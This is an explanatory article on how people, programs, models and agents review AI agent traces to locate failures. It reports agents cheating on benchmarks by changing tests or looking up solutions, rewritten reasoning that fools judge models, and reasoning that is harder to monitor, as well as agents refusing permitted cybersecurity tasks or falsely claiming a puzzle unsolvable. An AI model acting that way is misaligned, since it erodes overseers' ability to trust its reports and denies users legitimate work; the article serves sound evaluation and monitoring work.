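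This advantage may not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned overall, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that it misbehaves more. OpenAI still monitors the reasoning as an extra safeguard, but concludes that developers also need methods that don't rely on it.

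It makes sense to start with actions and observations because an agent can't change them by describing them differently. *Gaming the Judge* rewrote only the reasoning in 800 web-agent runs. With the most effective rewriting, the share of failed runs that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V marked as successful rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. In the hot spring run, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the wrong date at first but passed the run once the reasoning was rewritten. A warning not to trust the reasoning reduced the effect on GPT-4o from 27 to 18 points.

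When the reasoning was removed altogether, some judges recognised fewer of the successful runs, by up to 13 percentage points. This is probably because a list of clicks is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do. A reviewer can keep the reasoning and use it to understand an action without accepting it as proof that the action worked.

 

| Review task | Where to start |
|---|---|
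| Checking what the agent did and whether it broke a rule | Calls and observations |
| Stopping a harmful action before it happens | Reasoning |
| Finding out whether a known violation was deliberate | Reasoning, followed by reruns |
| Finding out whether a detail sways the agent's decisions | Reruns with the detail changed |

An admission in the reasoning is stronger evidence than silence. If the refund agent had written that it was ignoring the inspection rule, the shop would have good reason to investigate. The agent wrote nothing about an inspection, which could mean that it never had the rule, or that it had the rule and didn't mention it. The shop could test the first explanation by adding the current policy to the search index, rerunning the case many times and counting how often the agent asks for an inspection before it pays.

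## Which step caused the failure

The agent didn't check whether the goods in order 4471 had been opened, but it paid the right amount because they hadn't. Suppose instead that the customer had opened them, so the same seven steps led to a wrong refund and the shop lost €80. Suppose also that before step 1 the agent looked up order 4417 by mistake, noticed another customer's name and carried on. This slip is step 0.

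A developer who asks where this run went wrong could mean four different things.

| Term | Meaning | Opened goods |
|---|---|---|
| First error | The earliest wrong step, whether or not it matters | Step 0, the wrong order number |
| Decisive step | The earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success | Step 1, the search that returned the 2024 page |
| Root cause | The underlying reason for the failure, which may lie outside the trace | The shop left the 2024 page in its search index |
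| Visible failure | The point at which someone can see that something is wrong | After the run, when the warehouse opens the parcel |

*TRACE* (2026), which is unrelated to Kim and colleagues' method of the same name, includes a failure whose root cause is outside the agent's steps. An agent loads a file of instructions for paying suppliers, which wrongly lists the limit for the standard process as $50,000 instead of $25,000. The agent therefore sends a $45,000 invoice to the wrong department, then ignores two later fields showing that the procurement team must approve it. Correcting the agent's choice would fix this invoice, but the file would still have the wrong limit for the next one. The agent's behaviour doesn't cause every failure, and researchers set aside 12 of 100 failed runs for this reason in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026).

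A failure can also become visible long after the decisive step. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that had to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula. The decisive error came at step 2, when one agent fetched a file with the wrong date, but evidence that the file was wrong emerged only at step 11. A small model instead identified a coding error at step 6, which looked like the cause.

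### Defining the decisive step

To test whether a step is decisive, a reviewer can correct it and let the agent run again from there. Let S(τ) be the result of the original run τ, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let τₜ be a new run that keeps every step before t, replaces step t with a correct one and reruns the rest. Then:

t* = min { t : S(τ) = 0 and S(τₜ) = 1 }

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced this idea for systems in which several agents take turns, so their definition names the responsible agent as well as the step. They adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness", whereas in AgenTracer the agents redo those steps themselves. (The formula printed in *AgenTracer* has success and failure swapped, but its algorithm has them the right way round.)

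The two versions give different results for step 0. If someone corrects step 0 and every later step, the run succeeds, so a harmless slip counts as decisive. If someone corrects only step 0 and the agent carries on from there, it still finds the 2024 page and loses the €80. The rerun version is therefore better at excluding errors that did no harm.

Because reruns vary, a probabilistic version compares two success rates:

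rise(t) = P(success | step t corrected) − P(success | step t unchanged)

In both cases the agent keeps the earlier steps and reruns the later ones. The decisive step is the earliest one whose rise exceeds a chosen threshold. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that a better query would find the shop's current policy.

| Step | Correction | Success if unchanged | Success if corrected | Rise |
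|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Looks up the right order | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| 1 | Finds the current policy | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| 3 | Finds the current policy on the second search | 10% | 85% | 75 points |
| 6 | Holds the refund until someone inspects the goods | 0% | 95% | 95 points |

Correcting step 1, 3 or 6 would usually save the €80. Step 1 is decisive only because, by convention, the decisive step is defined as the earliest one whose correction is adequate. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 points changes the decisive step from step 1 to step 6.

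The convention makes sense when later mistakes follow from the earlier one, since the agent might not have repeated the search if the first one had worked. But the earliest step isn't always the best one to fix. If the shop required an inspection before every refund, it would also prevent losses that begin with other mistakes.

The decisive step also depends on which corrections are possible. If the current policy isn't in the search index, no query could have found it in either search. The decisive step is then either step 4, where the agent could have noticed that the page was old and asked a person, or step 6.

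In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) repair runs by finding the earliest step that the evidence contradicts, keeping the steps before it and redoing the rest. Without outside feedback, this raised scores on travel planning by an average of 10.7 points across five models, but by only 3.5 points on GAIA. They explain that GAIA failures typically involve evidence the agent never retrieved. The trace then has no contradicted step to start from, and repeating the search returns the same results.

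### Reading the trace

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs on general research questions. In 126 of them, a program had assembled a team of agents for the question, and the run had at most 10 steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, and had between 5 and 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. They worked from logs, so each label is a judgement about what a correction would have done.

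The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same steps in three ways:

- It read the whole trace at once and named a step.
- It read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it considered a mistake.
- It chose the half of the trace that contained the error, then half of that half, until one step remained.

Each cell below shows the accuracy when GPT-4o had the correct answer to the research question, followed by the accuracy when it didn't.

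| Method | Short runs | Long runs | Tokens per long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | None |
| Whole trace | 12.5% / 13.5% | 5.3% / 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 25.5% / 15.3% | 7.0% / 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Halving | 24.0% / 16.6% | 6.9% / 6.9% | 34,659 |

On short runs, reading the whole trace at once was less accurate than guessing for identifying the step that caused the failure. It was the best method for naming the responsible agent, with 51% to 55% accuracy, and for finding the step's approximate location. On long runs, it came within five steps of the labeled step 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for reading step by step.

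A model that reads step by step may stop at a harmless first error, such as one at step 0. Halving needs few calls, but the model can't undo a wrong choice. A 16-step run takes four choices, so a model that gets each one right 80% of the time would find the right step only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found the right step close to 0% of the time.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but one finding may still be useful. Although GPT-4o was usually wrong about which step caused the failure, all three methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent most often made the decisive error. A developer who reviews many runs could use these labels to learn which component needs work, even though they are unreliable for any single run.

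### Replaying corrections and planting errors

AgenTracer makes its labels by rerunning the agents. A model proposes a small correction to the first step, using the run so far, any error messages and the correct answer. The agents then redo the remaining steps. If they succeed, AgenTracer labels the corrected step decisive and stops. Otherwise, it repeats the process with the next step.

AgenTracer runs each correction only once, so a useless correction can appear to work by chance. Suppose the agents would succeed on 10% of reruns even without a useful correction, and the true decisive step is the tenth. The probability that at least one of the nine useless corrections before it appears to work is 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61. These chance successes bias the labels towards the start of the run. A correction may also include the correct answer, although the model is supposed to fix only the local error.

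For successful runs, AgenTracer instead corrupts a randomly chosen step, reruns the rest and keeps the run if it now fails. It then labels the corrupted step as the decisive one. The two methods produced over 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems working on coding, mathematics and general tasks.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used these runs to train AgenTracer-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. On runs held back from training, it found the labelled step in 57.6% of mathematics runs, about 36% of general runs and 18.9% of coding runs. The next table compares how it and other reviewers did on Who&When without access to the correct answers.

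| Reviewer | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |

The last row comes from *FALAT* (2026), a system that follows the dependencies between steps. Accuracy on long runs has more than tripled since the first tests, but FALAT still misses the labelled step in most of them. Its experiments used models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax 2.5, so newer models might do better, but that may not be enough. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) retested simple prompting in October and found that proprietary models were only modestly better than much smaller open ones on the long runs. Some of the misses may also come from doubtful labels.

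Planting errors makes it possible to build much larger datasets. Who&When Pro, which was built in much the same way, has 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). But planting can leave clues that have nothing to do with the error itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one group of runs by a text-game agent, no reasoning appears after the planted error. A rule that always picks the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time, so a high score on those runs doesn't show that a reviewer understood what went wrong.

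### Checking constraints

Some definitions don't require a rerun. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the step as the earliest incorrect action that contributes to the failure. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, look for the earliest failure in the causal chain that the agent does not recover from. Step 0 does not meet either definition.

In one Magentic-One run, this rule gives a different result from the Who&When label. The labelled failure involved the web-browsing agent, but the coordinating agent got around it by switching to the file-handling agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an agent invented a file path.

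AgentRx converts the rules of a task into constraints and checks each step against them. A constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. For the refund, it could be:

- guard: the step calls the refund tool
- assertion: an earlier observation shows that the goods are unopened

Some constraints come from the tool descriptions and any written policy, and others from earlier events in the run. In a test with a shop agent that reported 11 available T-shirt options, AgentRx wrote a constraint that checked this number by counting the options in the tool's output. A program checks constraints on structured data, and a model checks those that need interpretation. Another model then reads the violations and the evidence for them and picks the first step that explains the failure.

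The refund constraint would flag step 6, so the model would still have to trace the failure back to the search at step 1. AgentRx would also need the current policy, because nobody could derive the inspection rule from the 2024 page.

Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs that people had labelled by hand, which took 62.5 hours.

| Source of the runs | Runs | Median steps | GPT-5 alone | With AgentRx |
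|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash, which handles cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from two earlier datasets | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The last column shows the best of several versions for each source, so it probably overstates the gain a little. On Flash, the best version used a checklist of failure types and no constraints. Constraints seem most useful on τ-bench, the only one of the three main sources with a written policy. Even a cheaper version, which writes all the constraints in one go, raised the cost of a review from $0.05 to $0.18 per run.

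A violation can be real without being the cause of the failure. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that. A safety filter blocked the run much later, at step 51, and AgentRx identified the block as the cause instead of the earlier mistake.

### Rebuilding the agent's states

A coding agent may introduce a mistake that stays in the code for dozens of steps before a test fails. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool meant to make such mistakes easier to trace. The tool first converts logs from different agents into a common format, then arranges the steps in a tree. A step that changes the code or its environment opens a new state below the current one, while steps that only read files or inspect the system stay under the current state. A model then searches this tree, rather than the raw log, for the stage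 and steps responsible for the failure.

In the refund run, only the payment changes anything outside the agent, so steps 0 to 5 would share one state and step 6 would start another. The tree would show that, until it made the payment, the agent could have corrected any of its earlier mistakes without having to undo anything outside itself.

To label the runs, annotators worked backwards from the failing test. They found the step that produced the error, asked which earlier decision led to it, and kept going back until the preceding steps were sound or had nothing to do with the failure. On a 15% sample, pairs of annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

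The resulting dataset, CodeTraceBench, contains about 3,320 runs, including a more carefully checked set of about 1,060. GPT-5 had an F1 of 18.8% when it read the raw logs and 48.0% with CodeTracer, which also used about half as many tokens. Removing the tree lowered the score to 29.5%, so the tree accounts for most of the gain. These scores cover every step relevant to the error, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracies on Who&When or AgentRx.

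### When one correction is not enough

In the Millbrook library run, the search missed the 2024 report, the agent never opened the 2021 report, and it ignored the 2022 figure. Correcting any one of these mistakes leaves the total wrong unless the rerun happens to fix the other two. The run may therefore have no decisive step.

A reviewer could look for the smallest set of corrections that produces the right answer, which in this case is a set of three. But the number of combinations to check grows quickly with the size of the set. A 30-step run has 435 pairs of steps and 4,060 groups of three.

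Runs with several errors are common, at least in some systems. Barke and colleagues counted 295 errors in their 44 Magentic-One runs, and 68% of those runs had at least two. These counts don't show how often several errors together caused a run to fail, because some errors had no effect and others resulted from an earlier one.

Datasets differ in how they handle failures that can't be traced to a single step. Liang and colleagues excluded search runs without a single decisive step, while TRAIL, a set of annotated agent traces, marks the location of each error. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* labels every step that contributed to a failure. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. It gives both how often a reviewer matches the label exactly and how often the reviewer comes within one or three steps of it.

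A reviewer can also give a range of steps. *RecordRoute* (2026) describes recent work that returns a calibrated region of the trace instead of one step. For someone debugging an agent, "between steps 1 and 4" may be more useful than a confident wrong answer.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

Agents often fix their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs and found that agents recovered from 725 (51.7%) without outside help. In one web task, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure airport field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

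| | Desktop and browser tasks (OSWorld) | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Recovered | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps to recovery | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

A reviewer who reports the first error in a trace will therefore often blame an error the agent had already corrected. Recovery rates also vary by model. On the OSWorld tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The gap was about as large when Duan and colleagues compared the two models on the same tasks.

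Recovering from an error is not the same as completing the task. Duan and colleagues compared the results of 727 runs that contained errors:

| Errors the agent recovered from | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Easier tasks may produce both more recoveries and more successes, so the table doesn't prove that recovery caused the higher completion rate. But it does show that labelling the errors in a run is not enough to explain why it failed. Forty per cent of the runs in the first row failed even though the agent recovered from every labelled error. The annotators may have missed the decisive error, or the agent may have failed for another reason, such as running out of steps. In the last row, about a fifth of the runs succeeded despite errors the agent never fixed, so a reviewer who finds an uncorrected error in a failed run still has to judge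 whether it led to the failure.

Two models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. The researchers could see the models' suggestions, which may have influenced them. The study covers only four models and two groups of tasks. The refund agent might be less likely to recover, because a superseded policy page can look normal, while a wrong field on a screen is often easy to notice.

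If a monitor interrupted a live run at every error, about half of the interruptions would be unnecessary. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that identified 59% to 75% of the errors the agent would not fix, depending on the model. They did not test whether interrupting the agent at those errors would help it finish the task.

### When a replay is too costly or impossible

Testing every step by replay takes a lot of computing. If a reviewer corrects the steps of a 100-step run one at a time and reruns everything from each correction, the agent takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 steps. Estimating success rates from 100 reruns of each correction takes 505,000 steps, and the reruns with each step unchanged roughly double that.

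For order 4471, the shop also can't replay the original events. The €80 has left its account, and another run on the live system might pay the customer again. A fair replay would need simulated copies of the payment, order and search systems as they were on 9 April. Recorded observations can replace the tools only while the agent makes the same calls as before. Once a corrected search uses different words, the trace contains no result for it.

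If the shop has a simulation but not much money, it can combine reading with replay. A reviewer can work backwards from the wrong refund and pick out steps 1, 3 and 6 as the likely candidates, so the shop needs to rerun the agent for only those three. If it has no simulation, the reviewer can still name step 1, but should present it as a judgement about what would have happened.

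## How people, programs, models and agents review a trace

If a shop's AI agent gives one refund a day, a person can read every trace. At 10,000 refunds a month, the shop has to leave most of the reading to programs, models or other agents, but it still needs people to decide what counts as a fault and to check the automatic reviewers.

### Reading a sample first

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure that starts with people reading logs and ends with automatic review. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR (a non-profit that tests AI systems) and four other organisations. Their example is a set of agents that did worse than expected on cybersecurity puzzles.

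| Step | What the team did |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Asked whether something had made the scores invalid |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Removed empty and incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models |
| 3. Explore the logs | Read low-scoring runs and found agents refusing parts of the task |
| 4. Refine the question | Focused on refusals and listed the signs of one |
| 5. Develop a scanner | Wrote instructions for a model to classify refusals |
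| 6. Validate the scanner | Compared its answers with a researcher's labels |
| 7. Use the results | Counted the refusals by each model |

They call any automatic check of a log a scanner, whether a program or a model does it. They read transcripts before settling on a precise question, because a reviewer looking for refusals may overlook a missing tool. In a test of ability, they would deal with problems in the environment first, since an agent without the right tool can look unskilled.

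Whether to remove incomplete runs depends on what the review is meant to find. In the search experiments by Liu and colleagues, most runs that ended without an answer had not found a gold document. Dropping those runs would have hidden many of the retrieval gaps.

Human reading is slow. The people who labelled the failed runs in Who&When and AgentRx needed an average of 27 and 22 minutes per run. At 25 minutes each, 1,247 transcripts would take one person about 520 hours, so the choice of which ones to read matters. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. They would take some at random and pick others because they are likely to be revealing:

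- runs that reached a limit on tokens or messages, or met a tool error
- successes in suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent found a shortcut
- tasks that the same agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails
- runs by an agent that solved hard tasks and failed easier ones
- rare cases that matter a lot, such as a mental health crisis in a chatbot's logs

A small random sample can easily miss a rare fault. If 5% of refund traces contain the fault, a random sample of 20 will miss it about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

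A hand-picked sample finds more faults but exaggerates how common they are. Suppose 500 of the shop's 10,000 refunds led to a complaint. A reviewer reads 50 traces with a complaint and 50 without, and finds the fault in 20 and 1 of them. That is 21% of the traces read, but the estimate for all refunds has to weight each group by its size:

(20/50 × 500 + 1/50 × 9,500) / 10,000 = 3.9%

Almost half of that estimate comes from a single trace in the group without complaints, so the shop should read more traces from that group before relying on the figure.

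### Why the keyword search failed

In the low-scoring cybersecurity runs, some agents called key steps "too dangerous", and others stopped halfway. To see how common this was, Dubois and colleagues searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but the wording of refusals varies widely, especially across model generations, and some clear refusals contained none of these terms. A reviewer who read only the search results would have missed those refusals.

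The team then wrote instructions for a model to sort each transcript into one of four categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No refusal | The agent makes an honest attempt |
| Partial refusal | The agent refuses something but still makes real progress |
| Indirect refusal | The agent avoids the task without openly refusing |
| Critical refusal | The agent keeps refusing and never attempts the task |

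The model had to read the whole transcript, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later. The team began with 10 transcripts. After adding 10 more, they found that the scanner sometimes continued solving the puzzle instead of grading the transcript. They fixed this by explaining the scanner's task more clearly in the prompt.

Validation showed that the definitions did not cover agents that gave up early and claimed that the puzzle had no solution or that the test environment was broken. The team added this behaviour to indirect refusal and compared the scanner with the validation set again. Since they had used the same set to improve the definition, the second comparison probably makes the scanner look more accurate than it is. The wider definition also covers an agent that gives up because the environment really is broken, so someone has to check the environment before blaming the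 agent.

### Turning notes into categories

A reviewer looking for every kind of failure needs a longer list of categories, such as the 2025 Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers teams of agents. Its categories come from grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers start without categories and build them from their notes. Six experts read 200 traces from seven systems, averaging over 15,000 lines each.

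In this method, readers write a short note wherever something goes wrong in a trace. One reader might write "searches for a policy page it already has", and another, reading a trace from a different system, "asks a colleague the same question twice". The readers compare their notes and may decide that both describe a repeated step. They name and define that category, then check whether it fits the traces. The list of categories is ready when new traces stop producing new kinds of note. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

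A definition is of little use if two people apply it differently. To test this, three of the experts labelled the same 15 traces independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects the raw agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same mix of labels at random. Suppose Ana and Ben each label 100 steps.

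| | Ben: faulty | Ben: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: faulty** | 5 | 5 |
| **Ana: sound** | 5 | 85 |

- agreement: pₒ = (5 + 85)/100 = 0.90
- agreement by chance: pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82
- κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The two reviewers agree on 90% of the steps, mostly because both call nearly every step sound. Of the 15 steps that at least one called faulty, they agree on only 5. This disagreement lowers kappa but is hard to see in the raw percentage.

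The agreement score of 0.88 suggests that the experts understood the MAST categories in the same way, but the list may still be incomplete, and the experts could have agreed on wrong labels. MAST also counts a case as a failure only if the agents missed their goal, so it wouldn't count the skipped inspection for order 4471 if the refund happened to be correct. Dubois and colleagues recommend an "other" category, with an explanation from the reviewer, to keep new kinds of fault from being put in existing categories.

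### Labelling single steps

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for labelling traces step by step. In its example run, a coordinator agent answers a question by sending smaller questions to two workers.

| What happened | Correct? |
|---|---|
| The coordinator asks for notable American character actors | No |
| A worker answers "Charlie Chaplin" after four rounds of searching | No |
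| The coordinator asks the same question again | No |
| The worker answers "Marlon Brando" after four more rounds | No |
| The coordinator asks who owns KWPW | Yes |
| The other worker answers "Bill McCutcheon" after two rounds | Yes |
| The coordinator asks whether he is an actor | Yes |
| In its third round, the worker reasons that he is a software engineer, then answers "yes" | No |
| The coordinator gives the final answer, Bill McCutcheon | Yes |

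The final answer is right, so a single label for the run would be "correct", but the step labels show eight wasted rounds of searching and a check that contradicts the worker's reasoning.

Anyone producing such labels must first decide what counts as one step. The log stores a worker's thinking, searches and results as one block of text. If the annotator labelled only the reply, a "yes" would look like a successful check. Annotrace splits the block into rounds and leaves the surrounding reply unselected, so nobody labels the same work twice. It reads six log formats, including OpenTelemetry's, but recovers rounds only where a worker's reasoning is a single text field with tags marking the thinking, searches and results.

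The annotator also needs questions that fit the steps. In Annotrace, each question has a fixed set of answers and applies only to certain kinds of step. A question can depend on an earlier answer, so one about what went wrong might appear only after the annotator marks a step as critical. A model can draft up to three questions from ten random traces, and the user can edit them. When the goal was to find which step caused a wrong answer, one model drafted "Was this step correct?", with a rule to choose "no" only for a clear mistake.

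A model can then answer the questions before a person does. This takes three to five seconds per run and costs a fraction of a cent per call. Annotrace records whether each answer came from a person or a model, but a suggested answer can still sway the person who reads it. Dubois and colleagues want people to label validation sets without seeing the scanner's answers, so a team that uses Annotrace to label one should have people answer before the model does.

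Huang and colleagues had two models label six runs. The models agreed on 91% of 22 answers, with a kappa of 0.82. Ana and Ben agreed almost as often but had a kappa of 0.44. The models' labels must have been much more evenly divided than theirs, since a kappa of 0.82 implies that the models would have agreed on only about half of the answers by chance. Huang and colleagues don't compare the models' labels with people's, so the agreement doesn't establish that the labels were right.

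### Programs

A program is bad at finding refusals because a model can word them in many ways. It is much better at finding text in a fixed form, such as tool calls and error messages. One of the scanners that Dubois and colleagues released searches only tool outputs for "command not found" and lists the message, the tool and the missing command for each match. These matches usually point to a fault in the test environment, which the developer can fix without reading the agent's reasoning.

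The following rule checks for malformed and repeated calls. `REQUIRED` lists each tool's required arguments, which a developer can copy from the tool descriptions.

```
seen = set()
for call in tool_calls:                  # in the order they ran
    if call.tool not in REQUIRED:
        flag(call, "no such tool")
    elif REQUIRED[call.tool] - set(call.arguments):
        flag(call, "missing argument")

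    key = (call.tool, as_text(call.arguments), call.result)
    if key in seen:
        flag(call, "repeated call")
    seen.add(key)
```

In the trace for order 4471, the rule flags step 3, where the agent repeats the policy search and gets the same page. It would also flag a refund request without an order number. Like the near-duplicate rule of Ye and colleagues, it compares results as well as arguments, so it would miss repeated calls to a tool that adds the current time to every result.

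A flagged call isn't necessarily a mistake. If the refund tool returns the same error four times, the rule flags the last three calls. The agent may be stuck in a loop, which Dubois and colleagues list as a sign to look for, or it may be retrying sensibly after a network fault. The rule also won't flag 4417 as the wrong order number, because the request is well formed.

The check for missing arguments needs only the request, so the scaffold could run it before the tool runs and block a bad call. The check for repeats needs the tool's result, so it has to run afterward.

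### Models

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a model reviewer that looks for agents cheating on benchmarks. CAISI had evaluated too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript. Its reviewer receives a prompt with three parts:

- **Rubric.** This lists the known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, and an "other" category for anything else.
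- **Task information.** This includes the original score and the intended solution, such as the correct change to a piece of software.
- **Transcript.** This contains the instructions, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the results of those calls.

For each category that applies, the reviewer returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also mark cases where cheating led directly to the solution. CAISI gives the same prompt to three different models, combines their scores and reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5. With invented scores, this could look as follows:

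| Suspected cheating | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the published solution | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8.0 | Yes |
| Changed the tests | 9 | 5 | 2 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Guessed until an answer passed | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3.7 | No |

CAISI doesn't specify how it averages scores when a model reports nothing. If one model gives a 9 and the other two report nothing, the average is 9 if CAISI leaves them out and 3 if it counts them as zeros. A confidence of 7 also needn't mean that the model is right 70% of the time. Dubois and colleagues warn that models can be poorly calibrated and that their scores sometimes cluster around a few values. A team that copies the method should therefore choose its threshold by testing it on labelled transcripts.

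The message numbers let a person go straight to the evidence. They may also reduce false alarms. Models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and Dubois and colleagues find that this happens less when the model has to cite the passage.

The task information can supply evidence that the trace lacks. If the shop puts its current policy in the prompt, the model can compare that policy with the seven steps of order 4471.

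Long traces are harder for models to review because models tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text. Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting the trace into smaller pieces or showing the model only certain messages, such as tool calls. But some faults span more than one piece. A model given only steps 4 to 7 of the refund run would read "the policy in force" but not the 2024 page that fails to support it.

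### Agents that gather their own evidence

An agent reviewer can look for more evidence, unlike a model reviewer, which has to judge from what is in its prompt. Agent-as-a-Judge introduced this approach in 2024 for agents that write software. Its reviewer takes each requirement in turn, finds and reads the relevant files in the finished project, retrieves related parts of the trace, and then decides whether the project meets the requirement. To check a refund, a similar reviewer could open the payment system's records instead of accepting the confirmation at step 6.

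FutureSearch's *How to Debug AI Agents by Analyzing Their Own Traces with LLMs* explains why the company, which builds research agents, moved from model reviewers to an agent. When its developers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find problems in a trace, the model accepted the agent's claims too readily, often including the claim that it had found the right answer. The developers then wrote dozens of narrow prompts, each for one kind of error, and ran them on every step. This was more accurate but prohibitively expensive. Running 24 prompts on a 50-step trace, for example, takes 1,200 model calls. The prompts also found only errors that people had already thought of, and had to be updated when the agent changed.

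FutureSearch now reviews traces with Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. It follows written instructions that cover common failures, where to find the agent's code and the correct answers, and how to test an explanation. In one trace, an agent had to find the highest closing price between mid-April and November. It found a dataset that covered only October, stopped there and reported a wrong figure. Claude Code noticed this and, when asked for a cause and a fix, simulated further steps of the agent with changed prompts. Without the written instructions, Claude Code didn't check the correct answer and missed the problem. The company is describing its own tool and gives two examples but no measured accuracy, so its account shows what such a reviewer can do but not how often it succeeds.

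### Patterns across many traces

A reviewer can find some faults only by comparing many runs. One refund based on the 2024 page looks like a mistake by the agent, but 300 of them would suggest that the shop's search index needs fixing.

Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, built a team of agents to find such patterns. One agent, the orchestrator, takes a question from the user, such as why runs fail, and directs two kinds of helper:

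- **Scouts** read a small sample of traces and propose possible patterns.
- **Investigators** each take one proposed pattern and test it on every trace. They have a model extract the relevant feature from each run, then use ordinary code to count it and compare groups of runs.

An investigator labels the pattern confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The orchestrator can send out more helpers or write a report that gives how often each confirmed pattern occurs, the traces that show it and a suggested fix. The agents work on the traces through a Python program that returns only aggregated results, so the collection can be far larger than a model's context window.

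In one collection of runs on difficult academic questions, the system reported that in 94 of the 112 wrong runs that used Python (84%), the code ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing. In 19 runs the agent had cross-checked its work, but none of those checks found the mistake, because they tested whether the calculation was consistent, not whether it suited the question. The 84% is less informative than it looks, because if the code ran cleanly and the answer is wrong, the mistake must be in what the code calculated or how the agent used it. The cross-check result is more useful to a developer because it shows that adding more checks of the same kind won't help.

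Manglik and colleagues at Scale AI tested the reports by having experts use them to improve an agent's scaffold. The agent's score rose by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the strongest alternative system. They also had a model judge the reports, which is weaker evidence. In pairwise comparisons on two benchmarks, a judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the full system's reports 76.0% of the time. The figure was 65.6% when all helpers had the same general role and 29.9% when the orchestrator worked alone. Having helpers therefore mattered more than dividing them into scouts and investigators. The judge gave the full system's reports an average of only 1.41 out of 3 for how well they explained causes, gave specifics and suggested useful changes.

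### Cost and reach

| Reviewer | Cost | Reach | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Roughly 25 minutes per run | Tens or hundreds of traces | Any kind of fault, including new ones, and facts outside the computer |
| Program | Almost nothing | Every trace, and some calls before they run | Fixed forms, such as repeated calls, missing arguments and error messages |
| Model | Cents per run for a short trace | Every trace or a large sample | Meaning, such as whether the evidence supports a claim, within what the prompt contains |
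| Agent | Many model calls per question | One trace in depth, or a whole collection | Explanations that need a search, a calculation or an experiment |

People would need about 4,170 hours to review 10,000 refunds, or a month of full-time work for about 26 employees. A model could review them all for $500, at the $0.05 per run that Barke and colleagues paid for a review by GPT-5 alone. A program could flag the repeated search in order 4471. A model given the current policy could detect the missing inspection, but only a person could open the parcel to carry it out. An agent could find out how many other refunds relied on the 2024 page.

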